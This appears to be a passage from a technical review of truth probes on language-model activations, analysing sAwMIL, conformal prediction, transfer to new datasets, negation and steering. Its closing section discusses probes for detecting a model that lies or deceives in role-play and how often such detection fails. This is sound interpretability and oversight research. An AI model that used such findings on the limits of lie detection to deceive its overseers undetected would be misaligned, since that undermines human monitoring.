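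Dies and colleagues call the statements in step 3 retractions. The retraction rate is the number of retractions divided by the number of true statements that the first probe accepted. The table gives these rates, calculated from the study's counts for all 21 models together. It includes the mean-difference probe, which Dies and colleagues tested in the same way.

| Group relabelled as true | sAwMIL: cities | sAwMIL: medical | sAwMIL: words | Mean difference: cities | Mean difference: medical | Mean difference: words |
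|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, based on real names | 0.8% | 3.0% | 5.1% | 8.8% | 5.7% | 13.3% |
| Invented, based on fictional names | 0.9% | 3.1% | 5.7% | 8.0% | 8.2% | 20.4% |
| Fictional | 2.2% | 1.9% | 5.1% | 6.0% | 4.7% | 11.9% |
| Fictional, only claims true in the story | 1.8% | 2.0% | 4.9% | 1.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% |
| Random vectors | 1.9% | 3.1% | 4.8% | 40.0% | 53.5% | 78.9% |

Dies and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar statements generally cause more instability than familiar ones. The sAwMIL results offer little support for this. Relabelling invented statements led to more retractions than relabelling fictional ones for medicine, about the same number for words, and fewer for cities. Relabelling random vectors, which have no meaning and cannot be familiar, led to about as many retractions as relabelling invented statements for medicine and more for cities. Some of these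 retractions may therefore come simply from retraining the probe with extra positive examples.

Relabelling the invented statements based on real names as "true" also led the probes to accept more true statements overall. The city probes stopped accepting 97 true statements but began accepting 461 others. The medical and word probes also gained more than they lost. This would happen if the boundary had moved outwards to include the new examples.

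The results do show that sAwMIL is much less sensitive to such changes than the mean-difference probe. Dies and colleagues attribute this to the mean-difference probe's reliance on averages and covariances, which a new group of positive examples can shift. They regard that probe's retractions as a property of the probe, not of the language models. The same caution applies to sAwMIL, because this experiment changes only the labels and not the activations, so a retraction always means that the probe has drawn a different boundary.

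A second experiment looked at the models' answers instead. Dies and colleagues put 100 statements from one group into the prompt and then asked whether a true statement was true, false or neither. A retraction was a statement that the model called true without the added text but not with it. Half the models had retraction rates above these values:

| Statements in the prompt | Cities | Words |
|---|---|---|
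| Invented, based on real names | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Invented, based on fictional names | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Fictional | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Fictional, only claims true in the story | 0.17 | 0.29 |

The difference between unfamiliar and familiar statements is large here, and the order of the groups stayed much the same with 20 or 50 statements in the prompt. But a switch from "true" to either "false" or "neither" counted as a retraction. A hundred sentences about places like Staakess may make a model more likely to answer "neither" without changing what it has learned about real cities.

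Dies and colleagues also measured the probability each model assigned to the tokens of the second name in a statement. In the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, the average for statements about cities was 0.236 for true statements, 0.229 for false, 0.167 for fictional and 0.022 for invented ones. The average was thus nearly the same for true and false statements, and about a tenth as high for invented ones. This confirms that the invented names are unfamiliar to the model, and a probe could easily use that to identify the neither class without any information about truth.

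The study does not directly test whether is-neither detects missing support, because it uses only probes that separate true statements from the rest. A direct test would train is-neither on invented names and apply it to fictional ones. The right answer would still depend on which definition is used. Dies and colleagues label a claim about Bikini Bottom's location as neither because it is not a real-world fact. Under the definition with ζ and ξ, a model that has learned the claim well might have enough support to count it as true.

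### World labels and the model's knowledge

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad criticise other probes for using labels about the world as if they described the model's knowledge. Their own "true" and "false" labels also describe the world, since they come from GeoNames, DrugBank and WordsAPI. Only the "neither" labels describe the model's knowledge, because the model could not have learned anything about invented names such as Staakess.

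The third class partly addresses this problem by letting the probe mark a claim as one the model lacks support for, which a two-class probe can't do. If a model's activations for an obscure real city resemble those for invented cities, the is-neither probe can classify claims about that city as neither, even if the claims can be checked in an atlas.

However, the training labels don't depend on what the model knows. If the model knows nothing about Bissau, "The city of Bissau is in Congo" should count as neither, but it is labeled false, so is-neither learns to reject it and is-false learns to accept it. The neither class contains only statements with invented names, while statements about real places the model doesn't know are all in the other two classes. Training therefore encourages the probe to separate real names from invented ones instead of known facts from unknown ones.

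How much this matters depends on how many such statements there are. A probe can predict the locations of held-out cities only if the activations contain some information about where they are, so accurate predictions on new statements limit how often the model can lack such information. An SVM can also tolerate some wrong labels by giving those examples slack. The problem should be smallest for large cities and greatest for subjects like drugs, where the true statements include ones as obscure as "PR-104 is indicated for the treatment of tumors".

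Dies and colleagues found retractions that suggest where labels and knowledge may differ. They asked Claude Sonnet 4 to look for themes in clusters of retracted statements, then merged the themes by hand. Rare or obscure concepts were a theme for 15 of the 21 models, and ambiguous names for 10. Examples include the claims that Lima is a city in the United States (there is one in Ohio) and that a violin is a string. Many readers would also hesitate over these claims, which a single label of true or false doesn't show.

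Scoring has the same limitation as training. If a probe correctly detects that a model has learned nothing about a small city and outputs "neither", the test counts this as an error, because the statement is labelled true or false. The score therefore measures agreement with the databases and the ability to recognise invented names.

One could instead choose the labels separately for each model by adapting Ferrando and colleagues' procedure. One would ask the model several questions about each real city and move statements about a city into the neither class if the model answered none of them correctly. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that a model may guess correctly, or may have learned about an entity and still fail to recall the facts they asked for. The labels would also depend on the model's answers, while truth probes are meant to detect what the model represents internally, whatever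 it answers. But the is-neither examples would then include real names, so the probe could no longer succeed just by detecting invented ones.

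## Abstaining: conformal prediction

Besides predicting "neither", sAwMIL can abstain when its evidence is too weak to choose between the classes. A raw score is a poor guide to when it should abstain, because the same distance from the hyperplane can correspond to very different error rates. Suppose two probes each give 100 statements a score of about 1, and 95 of those statements are true for the first probe but only 60 for the second. A sigmoid converts a score of 1 to a probability of 0.73 for both probes, which is too low for the first and too high for the second.

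Conformal prediction gives each new statement a set of possible labels rather than a probability. It chooses the set by comparing the statement with labelled examples that were not in the training set. The user chooses α, the share of sets that may miss the correct label. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad set α to 0.1, so the sets should contain the correct label at least 90% of the time. A set with one label is a definite answer, while an empty set or one with several labels is a reason to abstain.

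### How split conformal prediction works

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad use split conformal prediction, which sets aside some of the data for calibration. According to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), this requires fitting the model only once but uses the data less efficiently. Full conformal prediction avoids the split but requires many more fits. The split version has five steps:

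1. Train the probe on the training set, then leave it unchanged.
2. Give each of the n calibration statements a nonconformity score, which measures how poorly its correct label fits the probe's output.
3. For a new statement, compute the same score for each possible label, as if that label were correct.
4. Count the calibration scores that are at least as high as the new one, call this number k, and compute the label's p-value, (1 + k)/(1 + n).
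5. Keep every label whose p-value is greater than α.

This amounts to a hypothesis test for each label. A low p-value means that few calibration statements fit their correct labels as poorly as the new statement fits the label being tested. The p-value is not the probability that the label is correct, and the p-values for different labels need not add up to one.

For a two-class probe, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad use the nonconformity score

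exp(−y·s)

where s is the probe's score and y is +1 for "true" and −1 for "false". The result is below 1 if the statement is on the label's side of the hyperplane and above 1 if it is on the other side. For three classes, they use

(1 − (p_y − the highest probability among the other classes))/2

where p_y is the probability that the combined probe gives to label y. If the probabilities are 0.95 for true, 0.01 for false and 0.04 for neither, the scores are 0.045 for "true", 0.97 for "false" and 0.955 for "neither". Only the most probable label can score below 0.5.

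### An example with 99 calibration statements

Suppose we calibrate a two-class probe on 99 statements. With α = 0.1, a label needs a p-value above 10/100, so 10 or more calibration scores must be at least as high as its own. The table gives invented counts for three new statements.

| Probe's score | Label tested | Nonconformity | Calibration scores at least as high | p-value | Keep? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
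| 1.5 | true | 0.22 | 30 | 0.31 | yes |
| 1.5 | false | 4.48 | 1 | 0.02 | no |
| 0.4 | true | 0.67 | 6 | 0.07 | no |
| 0.4 | false | 1.49 | 3 | 0.04 | no |
| 8 | true | 0.0003 | 99 | 1.00 | yes |
| 8 | false | 2,981 | 0 | 0.01 | no |

The first and third statements each get the single label "true", and the second gets an empty set.

One can also find the sets without computing p-values. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) sets a threshold at the (1 − α)(1 + 1/n) quantile of the calibration scores and keeps every label that scores no higher. For 99 statements, the threshold is the 90th lowest score. If the threshold is 0.5, the set includes "true" when the probe score is at least 0.69 and "false" when it is at most −0.69, since exp(−0.69) is about 0.5.

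### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee requires the calibration statements and the new statement to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from the same source are exchangeable. Under exchangeability, and if no scores are tied, the nonconformity score of the new statement's correct label is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when it is ranked with the 99 calibration scores. The procedure drops the correct label only if its score is among the ten highest, which happens 10% of the time.

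This reasoning doesn't assume that the probe is any good. As *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) explains, coverage depends on exchangeability, not on whether the predictive model is correct. Suppose a probe's scores are normally distributed noise with a mean of zero, unrelated to truth. With enough calibration data, it would return both labels for 80% of statements and a single label for the other 20%. Half of the single labels would be right, so the coverage would be 90%.

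Even a probe that makes almost no errors must leave the correct label out of nearly one prediction set in ten, because coverage also has an upper limit. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) gives this limit as 1 − α + 1/n when there are no ties. With α = 0.1, that is about 91% for 99 calibration statements and 90.1% for 1,000.

The 90% is an average over both possible calibration sets and statements. With 99 calibration statements, the coverage from one particular set typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points. Coverage can also differ between true and false statements. If 80% of statements are true, a probe could cover all the true ones and only half the false ones and still reach 90%. Calibrating each class separately would fix this, because the p-value for "false" would then depend only on false calibration statements. But *The limits of distribution-free conditional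 predictive inference* (2019) reviews proofs that no method can guarantee coverage for each particular input without assumptions about the data.

The guarantee also does not carry over to a new dataset. If we calibrate a probe on cities and apply it to drugs, the new scores may be systematically higher or lower than the calibration scores. Similarly, a threshold calibrated at full stops gives no guarantee at other tokens in the sentence, such as "city". "Correct" means correct according to the dataset's labels, which may not match what the model represents as true.

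### Making a two-class probe answer "neither"

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad compare sAwMIL with three probes that learn only from true and false statements, including the mean-difference probe. They add conformal prediction so that these probes can also answer "neither", which they do when the prediction set is empty or contains both labels.

The two-class probes are calibrated only on true and false statements. Statements about invented cities are not exchangeable with these, so the conformal guarantee doesn't apply to them. Whether a probe rejects them depends on where their scores happen to fall.

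The formula exp(−y·s) implies that the probe can answer "neither", by returning an empty set, only when a statement's score falls in a band around zero, between the two classes. This is narrower than Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's description of an empty set as a sign that a statement is too unusual for any of the classes. The nonconformity of "true" keeps falling as the score rises, so a statement that scores far above all the true examples fits that label better than any of them. In the table above, the statement that scored 8 got "true" with a p-value of 1.

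The width of this band depends on how the probe's error rate compares with α. This is an inference from the formula, not a finding of Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, but it is easy to check with a simple model. Suppose the scores of true and false statements are normally distributed with means m and −m, respectively, and standard deviation 1. About 10% of a normal distribution lies more than 1.28 standard deviations below its mean, so the probe keeps "true" for scores of at least m − 1.28 and "false" for scores of at most −(m − 1.28). The last two columns show how many unsupported statements would get the answer "neither" if their scores also had standard deviation 1 and were centred on 0 or 4.

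| m | Probe's error rate | Band | Set inside the band | "Neither" if centred on 0 | "Neither" if centred on 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1% | −1.72 to 1.72 | empty | 91% | 1% |
| 2 | 2.3% | −0.72 to 0.72 | empty | 53% | under 0.1% |
| 1.28 | 10% | none | – | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 31% | −0.78 to 0.78 | both labels | 57% | under 0.1% |

When the error rate is below α, the probe has to reject some correctly classified statements to lower its coverage to 90%, and it rejects those closest to the hyperplane. When the error rate is above α, it has to return both labels for some statements to raise its coverage. When the error rate equals α, the band disappears and the probe never outputs "neither", even for a statement that scores almost exactly zero.

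### The band in published results

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad plot the scores that a mean-difference probe at layer 13 of Llama-3-8B assigns to the city statements. The probe separates true from false statements well, but most of the "neither" statements fall in the true or false regions. They conclude that the probe relies on features that are only correlated with truth.

This varies between models. The table gives their results for the mean-difference probe on last tokens in six of the 16 models, again for city statements.

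| Model | True called false | False called true | True called neither | False called neither | Neither called neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B | 1% | 1% | 10% | 7% | 42% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 4% | 2% | 7% | 6% | 30% |
| Llama-3-8B | 1% | 0% | 8% | 8% | 17% |
| Gemma-7B-it | 3% | 6% | 3% | 4% | 14% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct | 9% | 6% | 3% | 2% | 3% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 9% | 5% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

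For true and false statements, wrong labels and "neither" answers add up to roughly 10% in every row, as the guarantee requires. The last two models have error rates close to α, and their probes almost never answer "neither" on any kind of statement, as we would expect if the band had nearly closed. The 2% for Gemma-2-9B-it is therefore weak evidence of where the neither statements lie, because a probe with such a narrow band would miss most of them even if their scores were spread around zero.

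The band doesn't fully explain how many neither statements a probe rejects. The probes for Bio-Medical-Llama and Llama-3-8B make similarly few errors and reject about 8% of true and false statements, but the Bio-Medical-Llama probe rejects 42% of the neither statements and the Llama-3-8B probe only 17%. The difference must come from where those statements lie relative to the band. The Llama-3-8B probe classified 66% of them as true and 17% as false, so most of them scored well into the range of the true statements. In this case, the evidence does support Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's view that the direction responds to something other than truth.

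These percentages may not all come from each probe's best layer. Those for Gemma-2-9B-it imply a Matthews correlation coefficient (a classifier score where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) of about 0.55, but Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad report 0.80 elsewhere for the same probe and dataset.

### A score that rejects both extremes

A different nonconformity score, such as the distance between a statement's probe score and the average for the label, could reject statements that score too far from zero. In the small model with m = 2, the probe would then keep "true" for scores between about 0.36 and 3.64, and "false" for the same range with the signs reversed. It would answer "neither" for 64% of the unsupported statements centred on 4, compared with under 0.1% before. But the band in the middle would be narrower, so the share of "neither" answers for statements centred on 0 would fall from 53% to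 28%.

This would still miss a statement whose activation is unusual only in directions perpendicular to the probe's, since those directions don't affect the score. Catching it would require measuring distance across the whole activation. Even then, an empty set would show only that the activation is unusual, which could be due to odd wording as easily as to missing knowledge.

The three-class score has a similar limit, because it compares the most probable label only with the second most probable. In the earlier softmax example, the first unclear statement, which two of the three probes accepted, had probabilities of 0.59 for true, 0.02 for false and 0.39 for neither. Its nonconformity for "true" is 0.40. The second, which all three probes rejected, had probabilities of 0.57, 0.17 and 0.26, which give a lower nonconformity of about 0.35. If the threshold were 0.37, sAwMIL would abstain on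 the first statement and label the second one true. The method can therefore fail to abstain on statements that resemble none of the classes, even though it abstains on those that fall between two.

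## Generalisation to other datasets

A probe can score well on new statements from its own dataset by using a feature that correlates with truth in that dataset but not in general. For example, a probe trained on affirmative statements about cities might rely on the close association between a city and its country. Testing it on new cities would not reveal this, and testing it on drugs might not either, since a drug and the disease it treats are also closely associated. Testing it on statements containing "not" would reveal it, so a probe can pass one kind of transfer test and fail another.

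### New topics

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad train sAwMIL on one of their three datasets and apply it to the test portions of all three. The table gives the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) averaged over 16 models, with standard errors in brackets. For these scores, the probe has to label every statement.

| Trained on | Cities | Medical | Words | Average on the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
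| Cities | 0.963 (0.003) | 0.624 (0.030) | 0.633 (0.025) | 0.63 |
| Medical | 0.818 (0.033) | 0.790 (0.009) | 0.698 (0.018) | 0.76 |
| Words | 0.896 (0.015) | 0.723 (0.016) | 0.868 (0.008) | 0.81 |

All six transfer scores are far above chance. But the averages in the last column partly reflect how hard the test datasets are. City statements are easy enough that the medical probe does better on them than on medical statements, and only the city probe's average leaves them out.

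A fairer measure is how far each score falls below that of the probe trained on the test dataset itself:

| Trained on | Loss on cities | Loss on medical | Loss on words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | – | 0.166 | 0.235 |
| Medical | 0.145 | – | 0.170 |
| Words | 0.067 | 0.067 | – |

The word probe still transfers best, but the city and medical probes are now much closer together, with average losses of 0.20 and 0.16.

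Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad attribute the word probe's advantage to the wide range of subjects in a dictionary, and suspect that probes overfit to the specialised city statements. Other differences may also contribute. The word dataset has the most training statements and three templates instead of one. It also draws on far more invented names, so an is-neither probe gains less from memorising them. Three training sets are too few to separate these explanations.

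### What abstention adds

With conformal prediction, the averages rise to 0.82 for probes trained on cities, 0.88 for medical statements and 0.86 for words. These scores cover only the statements to which sAwMIL gives a single label, and it would presumably have got many of the others wrong.

We can estimate roughly how many statements it skips. With three equally common classes and errors spread evenly among them, a probe with error rate e has

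MCC = 1 − 1.5e

The city probe's 0.63 then corresponds to an error rate of about 25%, and its 0.82 to 12%. To go from 0.63 to 0.82 by skipping statements, the probe would have to skip about 14% of them even if every skipped statement were an error, and a third if only half were.

| Trained on | Without abstention | With abstention | Share skipped, if all were errors | Share skipped, if half were errors |
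|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.63 | 0.82 | 14% | 33% |
| Medical | 0.76 | 0.88 | 9% | 19% |
| Words | 0.81 | 0.86 | 4% | 8% |

These shares are only approximate because the classes are not equally common in the real datasets. But they suggest that the city probe leaves many statements unanswered in exchange for its large improvement. We can't infer how many from the choice of α = 0.1, because statements from a new dataset are not exchangeable with the calibration statements.

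The scores with abstention are relevant to someone who can accept "no answer" for some claims. The scores without abstention are more informative about whether a direction found in one dataset also separates the classes in another.

### What the three datasets share

The three datasets cover different subjects but share a template style, and their "neither" statements all use invented names. A probe that detects unfamiliar names would therefore transfer to every dataset even if it captured nothing about truth.

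We can calculate such a probe's score from the class sizes. The first row below is for a probe that detects all invented names but guesses between true and false. The second is for a probe that separates true from false perfectly but never answers "neither", and divides the invented statements evenly between the other two classes.

| | Cities | Medical | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects invented names only | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
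| Separates true from false only | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| sAwMIL trained on another dataset | 0.82 to 0.90 | 0.62 to 0.72 | 0.63 to 0.70 |

On cities, sAwMIL scores well above both reference scores, so both abilities must have carried over to some extent. On medical statements, it must have kept some ability to tell true from false, but the score does not show whether it also recognised the invented drugs. On words, the city probe scores 0.633, only 0.08 above a pure name detector, so it may separate true from false definitions only weakly. Separate results for each class would measure how well it does this.

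The choice of layer also inflates the reported scores. For each model and test set, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad report the probe's highest score at any of the model's 26 to 38 layers. Finding that layer requires labels from the new dataset, which someone applying the probe to an unfamiliar subject would not have. The best layer for medical statements may also differ from the best one for statements about words, so a row of the table may combine results from several probes per model rather than one that works on every dataset. Choosing the layer on the training dataset and keeping it for all the tests would avoid both problems.

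### Comparison with other probes

In the same experiments, the mean-difference probe, TTPD and the three-class SVM trained on last tokens all transferred less well than sAwMIL. The mean-difference probe and TTPD performed even worse when they used all the tokens of a statement. These results favour sAwMIL, but the probes did not perform the same task.

The comparison treats abstention differently across probes. Statements on which sAwMIL abstains are left out of its score, while those on which a two-class probe abstains count as "neither", which may be wrong. The SVM has no conformal step, so it must label every statement. Its scores should therefore be compared with sAwMIL's averages without abstention, which range from 0.63 to 0.81.

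A second difference is that the two-class probes were never trained on "neither" statements. As the reference scores show, such a probe would score only 0.51 on words if it separated true from false perfectly but never answered "neither". A probe can therefore have a low three-class score even if its truth direction transfers well. Bürger and colleagues tested their probes on new topics using only true and false statements, and found that TTPD and the mean-difference probe transferred well. They also trained their probes on several topics, while Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained each of theirs on one.

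These results are consistent with each other if simple probes can still separate true from false statements on new datasets but cannot reliably recognise statements that lack support. One could test this by scoring sAwMIL and the two-class probes on only the true and false statements of a new dataset, with no abstention.

### Chat and base models

Probes transfer better in chat models than in base models, which have not had the chat models' further training on instructions and conversations. Without abstention, sAwMIL's average MCC on new datasets is 0.772 for chat models and 0.682 for base models. A probe trained on cities had a transfer score 1.6 times as high for the chat version of Llama-3.2-3B as for the base version. In Gemma-7B, however, probes transfer much worse in the chat version.

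Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad give a standard error of 0.002 for both averages, but the spread of the scores in the transfer table implies a value closer to 0.02. The gap of 0.09 is still large by comparison. However, the averages cover nine chat models and seven base models, and two of the chat models are Llama versions with extra biomedical training, so the comparison is not strictly between chat and base versions of the same models.

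### Negation

Levinstein and Herrmann found that Azaria and Mitchell's classifier fails on negated statements. According to Marks and Tegmark, Burns and colleagues' unsupervised method had similar problems, especially in models that generate text.

Marks and Tegmark tested a remedy in three LLaMA-2 models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They trained mean-difference and logistic regression probes on statements about cities, then on those statements together with their negations. They did the same with "larger than" statements, adding "smaller than" statements in the second round. They tested each probe on their other datasets, and also tested Burns and colleagues' method where they had pairs of opposites.

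Adding the opposites improved average accuracy in both cases. For cities, most of the gain came from negated translations, which suggests that the probe had learned to handle the word "not". The gain from "smaller than" is more surprising, because the other datasets don't resemble number comparisons. Marks and Tegmark suggest that training on opposites reduces the influence of features other than truth. In the two larger models, probes trained on both kinds of comparison classified over 95% of the Spanish translations correctly with all three methods. Transfer was weaker in the 7-billion-parameter model, where the mean-difference probe did worse than the other two.

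Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, argued that the earlier failures were mainly due to the language models, not the probes. They tested four kinds of probe on last-token activations: logistic regression, a small neural network, a linear SVM and the mean-difference probe. For each of Bürger and colleagues' six topics, they trained the probes on affirmative statements and tested them on the negations of those statements. They counted a probe as successful on a topic if its AUROC was above 0.5.

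| Language model | Topics on which probes succeeded |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, chat | 6 of 6 |

From the chat version of Llama-2-13B onwards, the four kinds of probe differed little. Bao and colleagues conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently, and that simple probes are enough to find it.

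Their threshold for success is very low, since an AUROC of 0.51 would pass. But it has a clear meaning in Bürger and colleagues' two-direction model, where the AUROC should rise above 0.5 roughly when the general truth direction t_G becomes longer than the polarity-sensitive direction t_P. The results in the table would follow if t_G grew relative to t_P as language models became more capable. Balanced training data cancel t_P, so they could help even in a weaker language model, provided it has a general truth direction.

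Bao and colleagues also checked whether the probes could create a truth direction from arbitrary activations. They replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers and trained probes on statements about animals. The AUROCs on held-out statements were between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the original model, so the probes depend on something the model learned.

sAwMIL has not faced the same negation test. All three of Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's training sets contain equal or nearly equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements. Their transfer scores therefore show how well the probe copes with new subjects, but not whether a probe trained only on affirmative statements would handle "not".

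### "And", "or" and answers to questions

Bao and colleagues trained probes on all the simple statements, both affirmative and negated, and tested them on statements joined by "and" or "or". In Llama-3.1-8B, all four kinds of probe exceeded an AUROC of 0.5 on every topic. They did worse with "or" than with "and" on animals, chemical symbols and translations. The training data already covered the facts in the combined statements, so only the sentence structure was new.

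Reading every token could be a disadvantage for conjunctions. In "Riga is in Latvia and Tallinn is in Norway", sAwMIL's is-true probe could respond at "Latvia" and its is-false probe at "Norway". Taking each probe's highest score gives no rule for deciding that a true claim joined to a false one makes a false statement. The last token comes after both claims, so its activation may already reflect the whole conjunction.

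Bao and colleagues then used questions with proposed answers instead of statements, again in Llama-3.1-8B. They took 50 questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, and paired each question with one right and one wrong answer. For TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, they sampled 20 answers per question from the model.

The probes also worked on both tasks, and the SVM did best. Putting a few solved examples before the question generally helped. On MMLU, using wrong answers in three of the five examples made almost no difference, so the probes appear to track the final answer and not how truthful the prompt is overall.

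Probes trained on 70% of MMLU's own question-and-answer pairs mostly had lower AUROCs than probes trained on simple statements. This suggests that a clean dataset can be more useful for training than a messier one from the target task.

The practical gain was moderate. Of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to the TriviaQA questions, 55.3% were correct. The SVM accepted 80.3% of the answers, and 64.1% of those were correct. It therefore kept about 93% of the correct answers but rejected only about 35% of the wrong ones. Part of the reason may be that the model often did not contain the information needed to identify an answer as wrong, in which case no truth probe could do so.

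### Steering on a new dataset

Transfer can also mean that a direction learned from one dataset changes a model's output on another. Marks and Tegmark asked models to label Spanish translations as true or false while shifting the activations at the end of each statement along directions learned from other datasets. A score of 0 means the shift had no effect, and 1 means the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it does true ones, or the reverse. The table shows the results for the 13-billion-parameter model.

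| Training data | Mean difference: false to true | Mean difference: true to false | Logistic regression: false to true | Logistic regression: true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Cities and negations | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Larger than | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Larger and smaller than | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

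The two kinds of probe classified the translations about equally well, but the mean-difference directions had much larger effects. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the difference was smaller, and logistic regression sometimes had the larger effect.

More accurate probes did not always steer the model more strongly. Adding "smaller than" statements made the probes more accurate on translations but weakened their effect on the output. The direction derived from likely and unlikely text steered well, even though it is a poor truth probe on other datasets. Marks and Tegmark point out that truth and probability are strongly correlated in the translations, so this direction may have worked by making the text seem more probable.

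Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad obtained a different ranking. They shifted the last activation before the claim's ending, such as the one over "in", and measured how much more this changed the probability of the correct ending than that of a random one. On their standardised scale, the larger of two shifts had an effect of 0.439 for sAwMIL's is-true direction, 0.411 for TTPD, 0.334 for the SVM and 0.155 for the mean-difference probe.

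This test applies the shift at a different position from Marks and Tegmark's and measures a different output, so the two rankings don't contradict each other. It also requires most of the directions to work at a new position, because the mean-difference probe, TTPD and the SVM were trained on the closing full stop, while sAwMIL was trained on every token. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad ran the test on 48 combinations of model and dataset, but they do not describe steering one dataset with a direction from another.

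### Added context

Bao and colleagues applied their probes, which were trained on statements, to science questions, yes-no questions and news summaries. Each prompt included a source text, which could support or contradict what the model learned in training. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probes also worked on these tasks, and adding answer options or solved examples generally made them more accurate. In Mistral-7B, adding answer options to the yes-no questions made the probes worse, as did adding a first example to the summaries.

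In these tasks, a summary counts as true if it agrees with the article, even if the article is wrong. A probe that does well on both statements and summaries may therefore track consistency with the available information rather than truth about the world.

Adarsh and colleagues measured the angles between truth vectors (true minus false activations) with and without context, using eight sets of statements that included fact checks, film synopses and legal texts. These angles are relevant to this kind of transfer, although the study did not apply one probe to both conditions.

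In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B, the vectors began to converge around layer 9 and were closest near layer 15. In the two smaller models, they stayed far apart until layers 14 to 16 and were closest at layers 20 to 25. After that, the angle between them usually levelled off, but it grew again in three of the four models when the text contradicted the model's knowledge.

Context also tended to lengthen the truth vectors, which moves true and false activations further apart. On fact checks about disputed borders, Adarsh and colleagues' measure of this separation rose by 8% to 18% in the final layer, depending on the model.

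If context turns the average truth vector by an angle θ without changing its length, a mean-difference probe trained without context captures cos θ times the new gap between true and false statements. That is half the gap at 60 degrees and none of it at 90 degrees.

However, Adarsh and colleagues calculated an angle for each statement and then averaged the angles, which can make the directions look less similar than they are. Suppose every truth vector is the sum of a shared direction of length 1 and independent noise of length 1. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a statement's vectors with and without context would then be about 60 degrees apart, even though the shared direction is the same in both. A probe averages over many statements, so most of this noise would cancel. This may be why Bao and colleagues' probes transferred to prompts with context despite the large angles Adarsh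 and colleagues measured.

### From statements to lies

A probe can detect a lie only if the model's activations reflect that a claim is false while the model presents it as true. Bürger and colleagues used role-playing scenarios to test this, and TTPD and the mean-difference probe, both trained on simple statements, correctly classified over 90% of one model's replies. Sampled trivia answers don't test for lies in this sense, since most of the errors may come from missing knowledge.

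Moustafa and colleagues' results on deception more generally are much weaker, and for one model they were mostly no better than chance. But deception can also mean misleading someone without saying anything false, which a truth probe should not be expected to detect. The difference from Bürger and colleagues' results may therefore be due as much to the kind of dishonesty tested as to the quality of the probes.

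None of these studies of negation, logical form, context and lies tested sAwMIL or another multiple-instance probe. Long deceptive replies would be a good test, since the one false claim may be far from the last token. HaMI outperformed a last-token probe on long answers, which suggests that selecting tokens could help. But a long reply contains many tokens that could trigger a false alarm, and giving the model a role or telling it to deceive may change the activations in ways that short statements about cities do not.
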